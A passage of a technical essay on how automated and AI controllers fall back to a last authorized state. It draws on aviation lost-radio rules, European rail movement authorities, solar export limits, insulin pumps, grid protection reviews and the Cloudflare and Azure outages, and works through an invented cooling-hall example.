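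The formula's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 units as equal to a certain loss of 0.1, which is reasonable for electricity bills but not for deaths. Designers should first set a limit on the probability of irreversible harm, reject every target that exceeds it, and compare costs only among the rest. If failure in the example meant a death and the limit were 1 percent, the approved setting would be unacceptable no matter how long the wait.

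Mankamo and colleagues give another reason not to decide by numbers alone. Their results could justify allowing more time for repairs after several failures than after one, so plant operators who were running out of time might be tempted to declare an additional failure.

### Why the cause of the trigger matters

An approved setting is still a plausible fallback after a lost link, but it may not be if the environment has changed. This difference changes p in the formula. If the approved setting is as reliable as the shutdown after a lost link, with p = 0.001, it is cheaper than the shutdown from the first minute. If the environment has changed and p rises to 0.1, the approved setting becomes cheaper only after about 109 minutes.

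The cause also affects what should happen next. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a car to make a minimal risk maneuver, including power failures, flash ice and events the designers didn't consider. A car forced onto the shoulder by heavy rain may be able to continue once the rain stops, although merging into fast traffic is itself risky. A car with a defective part may only be able to drive slowly to the next exit. EU rules let a fully automated car leave its stopping place only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause is gone.

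Kröger and Brettin developed decision trees for five of these reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Their work helps designers find cases they might overlook, but it doesn't show how often each case occurs or which response is safest.

A controller often can't identify the cause, and a storm can cut a link and change the environment at the same time. The controller can still compare present measurements with the conditions written into the approval. For example, a relay that has lost its link can measure the local current. If a necessary measurement is also missing, the controller should assume conditions have changed unless it has good evidence that only the connection failed.

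Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin pump already makes a limited check of this kind. It displays a message when the programmed basal pattern would deliver more insulin than the user typically needs, according to Medtronic's *What's new with the MiniMed™ 780G system* (2025). The message could reveal an outdated fallback before anyone depends on it. It covers only rates that are too high, so it would not help a user whose infection has raised their need for insulin.

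### Putting the targets in order

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes four fallbacks in order. If no command passes the robot's safety check, the robot stops with a braking maneuver that engineers verified beforehand. It can then back up to the last position where it had an acceptable command, search for a new plan among more options, and finally request a human operator. Stopping first makes sense for a robot that can stand still safely, because it leaves time for the other steps. But the engineers verified the stop only for states within the robot's operating envelope, so it is least certain to work in an out-of-model condition.

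The last automatic step is often the least tested. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks every recovery maneuver for safety before carrying it out. If none passes, the car brakes, which is a reasonable default but has not passed a safety check itself. Designers should therefore test the last step separately, with the earlier ones disabled.

A good order usually starts with an action that takes effect quickly and needs little diagnosis. It ends with one that doesn't depend on anything the earlier steps needed. The controller should alert a person at the beginning, since people need time to understand a problem. Each step also needs a time limit. In the cooling hall, for example, the controller can spend at most two minutes on anything else before it starts a third chiller.

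The list should also be short, because the logic for handing control between redundant systems can itself fail, as *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts, which cause wear and delay. Developers should record how often the system uses each fallback. A robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly isn't useful, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* requires reporting fallback frequency alongside the collision rate.

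### Four systems compared

*A protective relay* that nobody adjusts keeps its present settings, which may be harmless until the next fault. A person can't trip a breaker within a fraction of a second, so engineers have to prepare the settings in advance. The conventional settings are a good choice when the relay loses its communication link, as in the relay experiment. If new solar plants have made those settings unreliable, the grid operator could disconnect the plants, which wastes some energy but restores the conditions under which engineers approved them.

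An insulin pump can return to its programmed rate when the sensor signal disappears. The Omnipod 5's algorithm sets its own fallback rate but caps it at the programmed rate, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A badly learned rate could therefore give the user too little insulin but not more than the approved amount. The MiniMed 780G can run for four hours on a rate based on past deliveries, after which it may leave automatic mode (MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*). If the user's body has changed, as during an infection, they have to measure their glucose and may need the insulin pens that pump users are advised to keep.

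A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote assistants can keep driving until it finds a proper parking place, because its model still applies. If conditions have changed, any further driving relies on a model that may be wrong, so the car should normally stop at the nearest place it can reach safely. That place may become unsafe as traffic changes, but moving the car again is also risky. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator could lose the connection halfway and leave the car in a worse place.

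*A software agent that changes server settings*, such as how much traffic each machine receives, can often just stop, because the servers keep running on their last settings. But if the agent's latest change caused the problem, the agent should restore the previous settings. An on-call engineer can usually respond within minutes.

| System | Order after a lost connection | Order after a change in conditions |
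|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | 1. Conventional settings on all relays together 2. Engineer repairs the link | 1. An approved setting group that fits the measured grid 2. Disconnect local generation until the conventional settings fit 3. Engineer calculates new settings |
| Insulin pump | 1. Programmed rate or less, with an alarm 2. User measures glucose and takes over | 1. Alarm asking the user to measure glucose 2. Meanwhile the programmed rate, or a pause of up to two hours if glucose is low 3. User and care team adjust treatment |
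| Robotaxi | 1. Drive to a parking place 2. Wait for the link or a road crew | 1. Slow down 2. Stop in the safest place within reach, or stay put if someone may be under the car 3. Remote assistant, with a deadline 4. Road crew |
| Server agent | 1. Hold the settings 2. Engineer | 1. Hold the settings, or undo the latest change if errors have risen 2. Move traffic to servers with older settings 3. Engineer |

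These orders are starting points. A robotaxi would need different limits on a highway than on a quiet street, and a pump user who lives alone may need a more cautious order than one whose family can hear the alarm.

### When one cause triggers many fallbacks

An order of fallbacks that works for one device can fail when thousands use it together, so designers should ask the four questions again for the whole fleet. Disconnecting from the grid protects a single inverter or data center, but when many disconnected at once, the grid lost over a thousand megawatts. Pulling over works for one car, but Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder may not have room for several.

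The number of devices also changes T. In the illustrative example, suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to deal with a device. If one device falls back, the shutdown leads to the smaller loss. If 50 devices fall back together and share five operators, the first five are finished after 10 minutes and the last five after 100, for an average of 55 minutes. With that average, the loss per device is 5.6 for the shutdown and 2.5 for the approved setting, so the approved setting is now the better fallback, even though the individual devices haven't changed. During the Waymo blackout, the cars similarly relied on answers that came quickly only when few cars sent requests.

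The fallbacks may also fail together. If the failures share a cause, a 2 percent failure rate could mean that all 50 devices fail on one occasion in 50. Designers can reduce this risk by giving parts of the fleet different fallbacks, provided that each is safe on its own.

A fleet can also lose its approved configuration. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes internet traffic to customers' applications, saves a new configuration as "last known good" once it has spread successfully. On 29 October 2025 a faulty configuration passed every health check because the crash it caused came only in a delayed cleanup step. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and entered that snapshot, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*. Reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about four and a half hours.

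Microsoft has since changed the servers so that they keep handling traffic with the last working configuration even if their main process crashes. It also slowed the rollout of new configurations from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes, and put some of its own critical services on a separate fleet with a day-old configuration. The separate fleet is probably the best protection against a shared cause, because a new configuration that breaks every ordinary server will not have reached it yet. It would not help against a fault that takes longer than a day to appear.

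### Safe commands that make the task impossible

A fallback can keep equipment safe and still make the controller's task fail. Suppose a server agent freezes as its fallback at 6 p.m., when its next job is to renew a security certificate that expires at midnight. Every server keeps running, but customers may be unable to reach the site in the morning.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks for this kind of problem. They define a car's mission by the checkpoints it must pass, its goal, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts the command only if, at every predicted step, the car stays safe and can still complete the mission. Otherwise the car slows down and follows its lane.

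They tested the monitor in a driving simulator by inserting faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, in 108 runs per method. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 percent of its missions. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did no better and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked the mission's current state detected faults in 41 percent of runs, but too late to raise the success rate. The predictive monitor detected them in 59 percent of runs and raised the success rate to 73 percent.

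Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52 to 72 percent, but looking farther added almost nothing. With four steps, the monitor wrongly rejected about 8 percent of feasible commands in runs without faults. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the predictive monitor raised the success rate from 28 to 75 percent.

The fallback was the main weakness. It had started in all 30 of the predictive monitor's failed runs, and 24 of those runs included a failure of basic driving safety. Only nine involved a missed or late detection. Slowing down and following the lane was often not enough in dense traffic, so a better detector alone would not have prevented most of these failures. The results come from a simulator, and Tsai and Hariri inserted the same kinds of fault they had designed the monitor to detect. A real out-of-model condition could also make the monitor's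 predictions wrong.

Designers can still use the idea to choose between fallbacks that are equally safe. The server agent could hold every setting except the certificate, which a simple, approved program could renew. For a vehicle, preserving the mission usually requires more working equipment than stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that the capabilities a car needs after a fault depend on whether it has to keep driving in a reduced mode or only stop. A car that has lost its forward sensors might still be able to stop in its lane, but it should not try to finish the trip.

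## Writing down the last authorized state

A controller can return to the last authorized state only if a program can find that state and check within seconds that it still fits current conditions. The February approval in the cooling hall would fail this test because nobody recorded the load it was meant for. The word "last" is also ambiguous.

### Five meanings of "last"

On the afternoon when the load jumps to 8 megawatts, the fictional hall might have five different "last" states.

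| Meaning | In the cooling hall | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latest configuration | Two chillers at 19 °C, a draft that an engineer saved yesterday | Nobody has used or approved it |
| Last commanded | Two chillers at 21 °C, from the AI | The model behind it no longer applies |
| Last that worked | Two chillers at 20 °C, from this morning | It worked at 5 megawatts |
| Last approved | Three chillers at 17 °C, from February | The supervisor had seen only 6 megawatts |
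| Last confirmed after a trial | Three chillers at 16 °C, from a test last fall | The trial covered one day's load and weather |

On a quiet day all five may be identical, so a vague label such as "last good" can go unnoticed for years.

A program can identify the last state that worked without asking anyone, but it needs a definition of "worked". Suppose it saves any setting that has run for five minutes without an alarm. With two chillers at 8 megawatts, the air warms from 24 to 26.5 °C in that time, which is still below the 27 °C limit. The program would save this failing setting as good, and the hall would overheat a minute later.

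A trial gives better evidence. Suppose an engineer changes the settings of a router in another city, where a mistake could cut the engineer's only connection to it. With a *confirmed change*, the router saves its old settings, applies the new ones and starts a timer, say for ten minutes. If the engineer doesn't log in again and confirm the change before the timer runs out, the router restores the old settings.

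The timer has to run longer than a fault takes to appear. Ten minutes is long enough to discover that a chiller won't start, but not to find out whether 17 °C water can cool the hall through a hot afternoon. The crash in Microsoft's Azure outage happened in a delayed cleanup step, so a short timer would have missed it. A confirmation is also different from an approval, because a technician can confirm that a setting worked during a trial without being entitled to authorize it for the next six months.

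### When the latest file is the faulty one

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, shows how much these distinctions matter. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure on 18 November 2025 to a file listing the inputs, or features, of a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. A database query generated a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare installed it across its network.

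At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some permissions in the database. The query then began returning duplicate rows, and a list that normally had about 60 features grew to more than 200. The traffic software reserved memory for only 200. Its newer version crashed when it read the file, and from 11:28 visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

For a while the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. The pattern led staff to suspect an attack. Because some earlier files were also bad, a rule to "restore the previous file" could have restored one of them.

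At 13:37 the staff began working to restore a known-good earlier version of the file. By 14:24 they had stopped the system from producing new files and had seen the old one work. By 14:30 it was in use worldwide, and most traffic was flowing again. Stopping production mattered because the next file could have overwritten the restored one within minutes.

The software's limit of 200 features detected the bad file, but the software had no instruction about what to use instead. The older version didn't crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots based on the score turned away many real visitors. The effect of a default value, even one that may look neutral, such as zero, depends on what the next program does with it.

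Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, committed the company to using validated defaults instead of crashing and to releasing configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished this work. If its systems can't read a new configuration, they now reject it and keep the old one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old one is available, they either let traffic through with reduced functions, as with the bot model, or block it, depending on which does less harm.

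Keeping the old file is a good fallback here because an hour-old feature list still described bots fairly well, whereas an old cooling setting may no longer suit a changed load. But the software refuses only files it can't read. For readable files with bad contents, Cloudflare depends on the staged release, which monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change when it detects a problem.

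The five-minute cycle also complicates approval, because it produces 288 files a day and no person can review them all. People instead have to approve the program that makes the files and the limits its output must meet. The last authorized state is then the most recent file that met those limits, and the record has to include the limits.

### Aircraft that lose radio contact

Cloudflare's staff had to work out what to restore during the emergency. Some authorizations settle this in advance. When a pilot flies by instruments, air traffic control issues a clearance with a route, an altitude and a *clearance limit*, the point to which the clearance extends. The US rule for a pilot who then loses radio contact is 14 CFR 91.185, which eCFR's *IFR operations* reproduces. If the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, the pilot does so and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the rule covers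 three things:

1. *Route.* The pilot flies the last assigned route. If a controller was giving headings, the pilot flies directly to the point, route or airway that those headings were leading to. If there is no assigned route, the pilot uses the one the controller said to expect, and failing that the one in the flight plan.
2. *Altitude.* On each segment, the pilot flies at the highest of the last assigned altitude, the minimum altitude for instrument flight there, and the altitude the controller said to expect.
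3. *Timing.* If an approach to landing begins at the clearance limit, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the time the controller gave for a further clearance or, without one, to the estimated arrival time. If no approach begins there, the pilot leaves the limit at the time given, or on reaching it if there was none, and continues to a point where one does.

Under the altitude rule, the pilot flies at the last assigned altitude, or higher where the route requires it. In an example from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a pilot is assigned 7,000 feet, but one part of the route requires at least 9,000. The pilot climbs to 9,000 for that part, then descends to the assigned 7,000 on a later airway, even though the minimum there is 5,000.

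In the cooling hall, the approved state could likewise be "at least three chillers" rather than "three chillers". If four are running when the fallback begins, an exact setting would shut one down during an overload.

The rule also helps other pilots. According to the FAA's *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers manage traffic on the assumption that the silent pilot is following it. The pilot sets the transponder to code 7600 to report the radio failure. An AI controller should likewise announce which fallback is in force, because a fallback that others can predict is safer than a slightly better one that surprises them.

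The FAA concedes that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every situation. Pilots have to use judgment in the remaining cases, and they may deviate from the rules in an emergency. An AI controller outside its validity envelope has no comparable judgment to fall back on, so its record needs an explicit entry for cases the other entries don't cover.

### Trains and the end of an authority

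Because a train can stop, its permission to move can expire. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train needs a *movement authority*. The entry *Movement authority* from ERA, the European Union's rail agency, defines this as permission to run to a specific location. ERA's *ERTMS/ETCS Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) gives the end of authority a target speed of zero. A train that receives no further messages therefore already has an instruction to stop there.

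Suppose a train is traveling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) and its authority ends 3,000 m ahead. If it brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs

v²/2a = 44.4²/1.4 ≈ 1,410 m

to stop. It can continue at full speed for another 1,590 m, or about 36 seconds, and then has to brake unless a longer authority arrives.

An authority can also expire after a set time. It may consist of several sections of track, each with its own timer. When a timer runs out, that section is no longer available and the authority becomes shorter, according to ERA's *Section timer*. The time limit has to allow for braking. If the authority shrank to a point 1,000 m ahead of the train in the example, the train would overrun it by about 400 m. Likewise, whenever a permission expires during operation, the equipment must still be able to reach its next safe state.

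A separate time limit applies to radio silence. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, describes how a train on a radio-controlled line can react when it receives no messages for longer than a nationally chosen time. It can make an emergency stop, brake normally or do nothing. If it brakes to a standstill and still has no new authority, its old authority now ends where it is standing. The driver may then move on only with the signaller's permission. This rule prevents a train from resuming an old authority after a long silence, when the track ahead may no longer be free.

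Under the "do nothing" option, the train must still stop at the end of its existing authority, so the option is less careless than it sounds.

ETCS also checks whether an authority fits the train that holds it. The track equipment can send the requirements of the route ahead, including axle load, vehicle outline and power supply. If the train doesn't meet one of them, the authority ends where the unsuitable stretch begins. If the train has no stored data on gradients and speed restrictions, it makes an emergency stop. ETCS thus encodes both the assumptions and the response to missing data as rules a machine can apply.

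### Solar systems and their default limit

Rooftop solar is a closer parallel to an AI controller because a distant computer keeps changing the approved setting. Australian grid companies send these changes using a local version of IEEE 2030.5, an international communication standard for solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. The *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) from DEIP, a program of Australian government and energy bodies, describes how a company's server sends each site a schedule of limits, such as the most power it may export to the grid during the next hour. The server can also send a *default control*, which applies when no scheduled limit is active.

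If the connection fails, the site follows its stored schedule to the end and then switches to the default, or to the fixed limits in its connection agreement if the server never supplied a default. As in the aviation rule, the site always has something to fall back on. Sites must be able to store at least 24 scheduled limits. Twenty-four limits cover a day if each lasts an hour, but only two hours if each lasts five minutes, so how long a device can manage without contact depends on the length of each setting as well as the number stored.

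In South Australia, customers on the flexible plan can export up to 10 kilowatts per phase when the grid has room, according to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*. The lower limit, usually 1.5 kilowatts but zero where the grid is weak, also applies to equipment that is offline. SA Power Networks warns customers in a leaflet that losing their internet connection reduces their exports until the system reconnects, which gives them a reason to fix the connection.

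The default is safe because it is low. The company offers the same 1.5 kilowatts as a permanent limit to customers without the flexible plan, so it presumably expects the grid to accept that much nearly all the time. An approved state that fits almost any condition needs far fewer checks than one that fits only some. In an emergency, however, the grid company may order all exports to zero, and a site that is offline won't receive the order and may continue to export 1.5 kilowatts.

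DEIP also tries to prevent the mass reactions that caused problems on North American grids. Suppose 10,000 homes with 10-kilowatt systems lose contact, and their last scheduled limit is 5 kilowatts. If they all dropped to 1.5 kilowatts when the schedule ended, the grid would lose up to 35 megawatts at once. The usual ramp of about 28 watts a second per home spreads the drop over roughly two minutes. DEIP recommends that companies also taper the schedule so that its final limits are close to the default.

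A return rule can easily be ambiguous about what happens after an interruption. Suppose a site has a limit of 5 kilowatts from noon to 3 p.m., and a higher-priority order sets the limit to zero from 1 to 2 p.m. Under the older rules, the site doesn't resume the interrupted limit at 2 p.m., so with nothing else scheduled it goes to the default. The 2023 version of IEEE 2030.5 returns it to 5 kilowatts. DEIP prefers the newer behavior but accepts both during the transition, so two neighboring houses could correctly follow the same orders and end up at different limits.

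The second concerns acknowledgments. The program that receives a site's limits may run in the cloud, and it reports an order as received even if it has no connection to the site. Only a later message shows that the equipment has started to respond, so a log of received commands can't prove which limits were in force.

Grid companies in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory test the default on site before they accept an installation. In the procedure in Ausgrid's *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025), the server sets a default of 1.5 kilowatts and checks that exports stay below it, with a margin of 0.2. The test fails if the site exports less than 0.5 kilowatts, because a system that is barely running would meet any limit. The server then orders zero exports and monitors the response. The procedure tests the setting well, but it never cuts the connection, so it doesn't show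 that the site adopts the default when contact is lost.

### The fields of a usable record

These cases suggest what an AI controller's record must contain. The first field is the configuration itself, with a version number. This field should also identify the equipment and software the configuration was written for, which engineers call a baseline. ERA's glossary describes configuration management, the wider discipline, as documenting a system's characteristics, controlling and recording changes to them, and verifying that the system still complies. Without that verification, an intact record may describe a plant that has since changed.

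The *approver* field needs a role as well as a name, because a person's role limits what they can approve. The hall's shift supervisor may have authority to set water temperatures but not to pause a tenant's computing jobs. A fallback that does both would then need two approvals. The evidence for each setting belongs beside the signature, so that a later reader can tell a tested setting from one that only seemed reasonable.

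*Conditions* should be measurements that don't pass through the decision model, and the record should specify what happens if one is missing. An *expiry* can be a date, an event or both. What to do with an expired record depends on the alternative. Where a safer state has little downside, as in the hall, the controller can reject the record. For a pump user with no other programmed rate, an old rate with a loud alarm is probably better than no insulin.

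*Dependencies* include other devices and whatever the controller needs in order to read and apply the record. During the November outage, some Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had failed. The company's own security systems also kept staff from tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services.

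The remaining fields are the *transition steps*, with time limits, and the state to use if the record is unreadable, expired or unsuitable. The controller needs a separate copy of that state, preferably in simple local equipment, because an entry stored only in the record would be lost if the file were damaged.

### A record for the cooling hall

After the overload, the hall's engineers might replace the February approval with this record. All of its entries are invented.

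| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Cooling fallback, version 8. Replaces version 7 (February) |
| Baseline | Four 3-megawatt chillers, four pumps, control software 5.2 |
| Settings | At least three chillers, each with its pump. Water at 17 °C |
| Approved by | Shift supervisor for the cooling, operations manager for pausing jobs, 14 September |
| Evidence | Six-hour trial at 7.6 to 8.4 megawatts. Air stayed below 25 °C |
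| Conditions | Load at most 8.5 megawatts. Predicted peak air temperature at most 26.5 °C. Both sensors working |
| Expires | 14 December, or earlier if anyone changes a chiller, a pump, the rack layout or the control software, or a tenant adds more than 0.5 megawatts |
| Depends on | Grid power, the load meter, the air sensors and the local plant controller. Does not need the AI, the office network or the login server |
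| Transition | 1. Block the AI's commands and alert the operator. 2. Start the third pump and check its flow. 3. Start the third chiller. If it doesn't confirm within one minute, start the fourth pump and chiller. 4. Lower the water to 17 °C by 1 °C a minute |
| After a manual override | Return to this record if its conditions hold, never directly to the AI |
| If the record can't be used | Above 24 °C, run all four chillers with the coldest water. Otherwise keep the present number running. Pause jobs that can wait if the predicted peak is above 26.5 °C. If the load meter or air sensors have failed, run all four chillers and call the operations manager |

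The predicted peak comes from a formula that the engineers can check by hand. Each megawatt of excess heat warms the air by 0.25 °C a minute, two chillers remove 6 megawatts, and a third takes four minutes to start. If the load L is above 6 megawatts and the air is now at T, the peak is

T + 0.25 × (L − 6) × 4 = T + L − 6

At 8 megawatts and 24.2 °C, the result is 26.2 °C, so the controller can use the record. If the third chiller fails to confirm and the fourth starts a minute later, the air reaches 26.7 °C, which is still below the 27 °C limit.

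At 10 megawatts, the load is outside the record's range and the predicted peak is 28.2 °C. Four chillers could handle that load once they were all running, but the hall would overheat before then. To keep the peak at 26.5 °C, the controller has to pause 1.7 megawatts of computing for those four minutes, reducing the load to 8.3 megawatts.

A fixed temperature limit would have been simpler, but to be safe at 8.5 megawatts it would have to be 24 °C, the hall's normal temperature. The formula avoids this, but it depends on how fast the air warms. Moving the racks could change that rate, so a new rack layout ends the approval.

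A cautious supervisor might argue that starting both standby chillers at once is simpler still and costs little. That would be reasonable in this hall, and the record would then list four chillers instead of three. A detailed record is more valuable where the safest state has serious drawbacks, such as stopping production or interrupting a patient's treatment.

### Why devices must revert as a set

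Version 8 is safe only if every device uses it. If the chillers return to it and the pumps don't, the third chiller may shut down for lack of water. Five devices, each on either the old or the new settings, have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Engineers designed two of them, and probably nobody has tested the other 30.

If the five devices always change one at a time in the same order, the plant passes through only four mixed combinations. Engineers can test each one and choose an order in which all four are safe to stay in, because a device may fail partway through the sequence. In the hall, the pump has to start before its chiller. Where no safe order exists, the devices have to change at the same moment, as the relays in the earlier experiment tried to do.

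Devices that share a limit must also share a fallback. The Australian export limit applies to the whole site, so if a house has two solar inverters and each falls back to a limit of 1.5 kilowatts, the house can export 3 kilowatts. DEIP therefore requires the equipment on a site to meet the limit together.

Each device should store the version number of the whole set along with its own settings, so that the controller can compare versions before and after the change. Without this check, a mixture of versions can look like a much stranger fault, as it did at Cloudflare when a partly updated database made the entire network alternately fail and recover.

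A device that was switched off during the change needs a rule for rejoining. DEIP has a sensible one for solar systems. A system that loses grid power deletes its stored schedule, adopts the default and requests new limits from the server. If it loses only its connection to the server, it keeps the schedule. Likewise, a pump controller in the hall that restarts after a power cut should check which version is in force before it applies its stored settings.

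Only devices that depend on one another, such as the pumps and chillers in one hall, need to revert together. The record should therefore name every device in its set, so that a program doesn't extend the simultaneous change to every site that uses the same software.

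## Keeping the last authorized state current and tested

The cooling hall's new record was accurate when the engineers approved it in September. Suppose three tenants then add 0.4 megawatts of servers each, one tenant a month. No single addition reaches the 0.5 megawatts that would end the approval, but together they raise the load from 8 to 9.2 megawatts, more than three chillers can remove. Meanwhile the engineers have retrained the AI, which now runs a fourth chiller, so the air stays at 24 °C and no alarm sounds.

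The record's load limit prevents the worst outcome, because the controller would reject version 8 at loads above 8.5 megawatts and start all four chillers. But the hall has lost its approved fallback without anyone deciding that it should, and only the last resort is left. The program that applies the record may also have stopped working, because nobody has run it since the trial.

Some approved states become outdated within minutes. Suppose a drone takes off from a boat moving at 5 m/s and stores its launch point as the place to return to if it loses contact. Ten minutes later the boat is 3 km from that point, and the drone would return to open water.

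### Pump settings that users rarely need

Many automated insulin pumps fall back to programmed basal rates that they otherwise seldom use alone, so those settings can become outdated. *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that children and adolescents kept their pumps in automatic mode 94 to 97 percent of the time.

The programmed rates matter more in automatic mode on some systems than on others. Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm builds on them, according to *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, so a wrong rate affects everyday treatment and the user has a reason to correct it. Omnipod's automated system starts from the programmed rates, then adapts to the insulin it has delivered and generally settles after six to nine days. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin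 Delivery System* describes its dosing as "decoupled from user-selected basal parameters". This saves the user work, but it also means that everyday treatment no longer reveals when the programmed rates are wrong. Those rates still matter because they cap the rate that the Omnipod 5 uses when its sensor fails.

Insulin delivery changes during automated use, but not in a consistent direction. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, the basal share of total insulin rose from 36.5 to 43.8 percent over a year. The amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin was set to cover fell from 16.2 to 10.1 grams, so the dose for a 60-gram meal rose from 3.7 to 5.9 units. However, these children had switched from injections and were also a year older. In *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, the basal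 share fell from 43.6 percent in manual mode to 38.3 percent after three months of automatic mode. The tubeless pump study found a small drop in the basal dose after one month, but no significant difference from the starting dose after three or six months.

Part of the disagreement may come from how pumps classify insulin. The MiniMed 780G gives some of its automatic insulin as correction doses, which don't count as basal. All these figures describe what the pumps delivered in automatic mode, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the programmed rates would still suit the user.

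In *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025) note that a clinician's recommended basal rates typically stay the same for several months between visits, which is a particular concern for growing children. They analyzed about 45 days of data from each of 12 adults. If the basal rate is right, glucose should stay level between meals, but in these adults it changed by anything from −25.5 to +46 mg/dL in an hour. At the upper end, a user's glucose would rise from 110 mg/dL to above 180, the top of the recommended range, in just over an hour and a half.

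The study links 286 of its 288 hourly values to incorrect rates. The target is no change at all, and even small deviations seem to count as errors, so that proportion is less alarming than it sounds. The study is good evidence that programmed rates are often inaccurate, but because its 12 adults used pumps without full automation, it can't show that the rates get worse while an algorithm is in charge. That is plausible, and automatic mode certainly gives users fewer chances to notice errors.

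### How often grid operators review their settings

The same problem affects automatic schemes that protect whole regions of a power grid. A *remedial action scheme* responds to a dangerous condition with a prepared action, such as disconnecting a generator when a particular line fails. According to *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, a project description from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, renewable energy and smart controllers are producing unusual power flows that may invalidate existing settings. An invalid scheme could contribute to a cascading failure. Engineers traditionally calculate the settings in slow offline studies and typically make them over-conservative, so the schemes sometimes disconnect generators needlessly. The laboratory was promoting faster simulation tools and doesn't report how many settings have become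 invalid.

The North American standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (NERC, 2023) sets review periods for these schemes, and NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* sets them for ordinary relays.

| Equipment | What the owner or planner must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial action scheme | Evaluate whether it still works and doesn't interfere with other schemes | At least every 5 years |
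| Remedial action scheme | Test that it functions | At least every 6 years, or 12 if a failure could do only limited damage |
| Remedial action scheme | Analyze an operation, or a failure to operate | Within 120 days |
| Relays | Study whether they still trip in the right order, or compare fault currents with a baseline and do the study if they differ by 15 percent | At least every 6 years |

The owner of a remedial action scheme also needs approval before changing what the scheme monitors, what it does or how much backup equipment it has. But a new solar farm nearby can make a scheme less effective without changing it. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), NERC's draft of the standard, justifies periodic evaluation on the grounds that the grid's layout or operating conditions may have changed since the last one. If such a change doesn't trigger an earlier study, it could go unexamined for almost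 five years.

The comparison of fault currents has a similar gap, because the owner only has to make it once every six years, not continuously. If the current falls by 20 percent one month after a comparison, the owner may not find out until the next one.

The six-year period was a compromise. FERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults and Specific Training* (2018) records that El Paso Electric, a utility, thought six years was too short and that the studies would distract from more useful work. Two of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability wanted more frequent studies, and one suggested every 24 months. FERC accepted NERC's view that six years balanced the cost of the studies against the effect of gradual changes in fault current. Six years may be reasonable for a transmission line, but it gives no guidance on how often to review the fallback of an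 AI-run plant.

### Calculating a review interval

A designer can calculate an interval from how fast conditions change and how much change the fallback can tolerate. Take the invented plant for which holding the last command is better than zeroing it only while the disturbance stays above half its original value. Suppose the disturbance was D = 10 when a supervisor approved the setting, and it falls by r = 0.5 a day. It reaches half its original value after

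D/(2r) = 10/(2 × 0.5) = 10 days

From then on, the approved setting is worse than no command. Even for this illustrative plant, ten days would be a poor choice of interval. Each unit of change in the disturbance moves the plant 5 units from its target, so on day ten the held setting leaves it 25 units away, and it may have become unsafe long before then.

A better calculation starts from the largest change e that the approved setting can tolerate. If the plant must stay within 10 units of its target, then e = 2. The interval should also allow for the fastest plausible drift, r_max, and for the time ℓ that a review takes:

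T = e/r_max − ℓ

With a drift of up to 0.8 a day and a one-day review, the interval is 2/0.8 − 1 = 1.5 days. This is much shorter than the ten-day limit, mainly because the plant has to remain safe, not just do better than it would with no command.

In the cooling hall, the engineers approved version 8 for loads up to 8.5 megawatts when the load was about 8, so the margin e is 0.5 megawatts. If tenants add 0.4 megawatts a month, the margin lasts a little over five weeks. Allowing a week for the review leaves about four weeks between reviews. The December expiry date was therefore too late for a hall growing this fast, although it would have suited one with a stable load.

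Some disturbances wander up and down instead of drifting in one direction. If the daily changes are independent and have a standard deviation s, the typical change after T days is s√T. To keep two standard deviations within the tolerance, the interval has to satisfy 2s√T ≤ e, so

T = (e/2s)²

With e = 2 and s = 0.5, this gives four days, before subtracting the time for the review. With s = 0.25, it gives sixteen. Halving the daily variation therefore quadruples the time a plant can wait, whereas halving a steady drift only doubles it.

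Both formulas apply only when conditions change gradually. If a tenant switches on a 2-megawatt cluster in an afternoon, no reasonable review interval is short enough to keep the last authorized state current.

### Dates, triggers and live simulation

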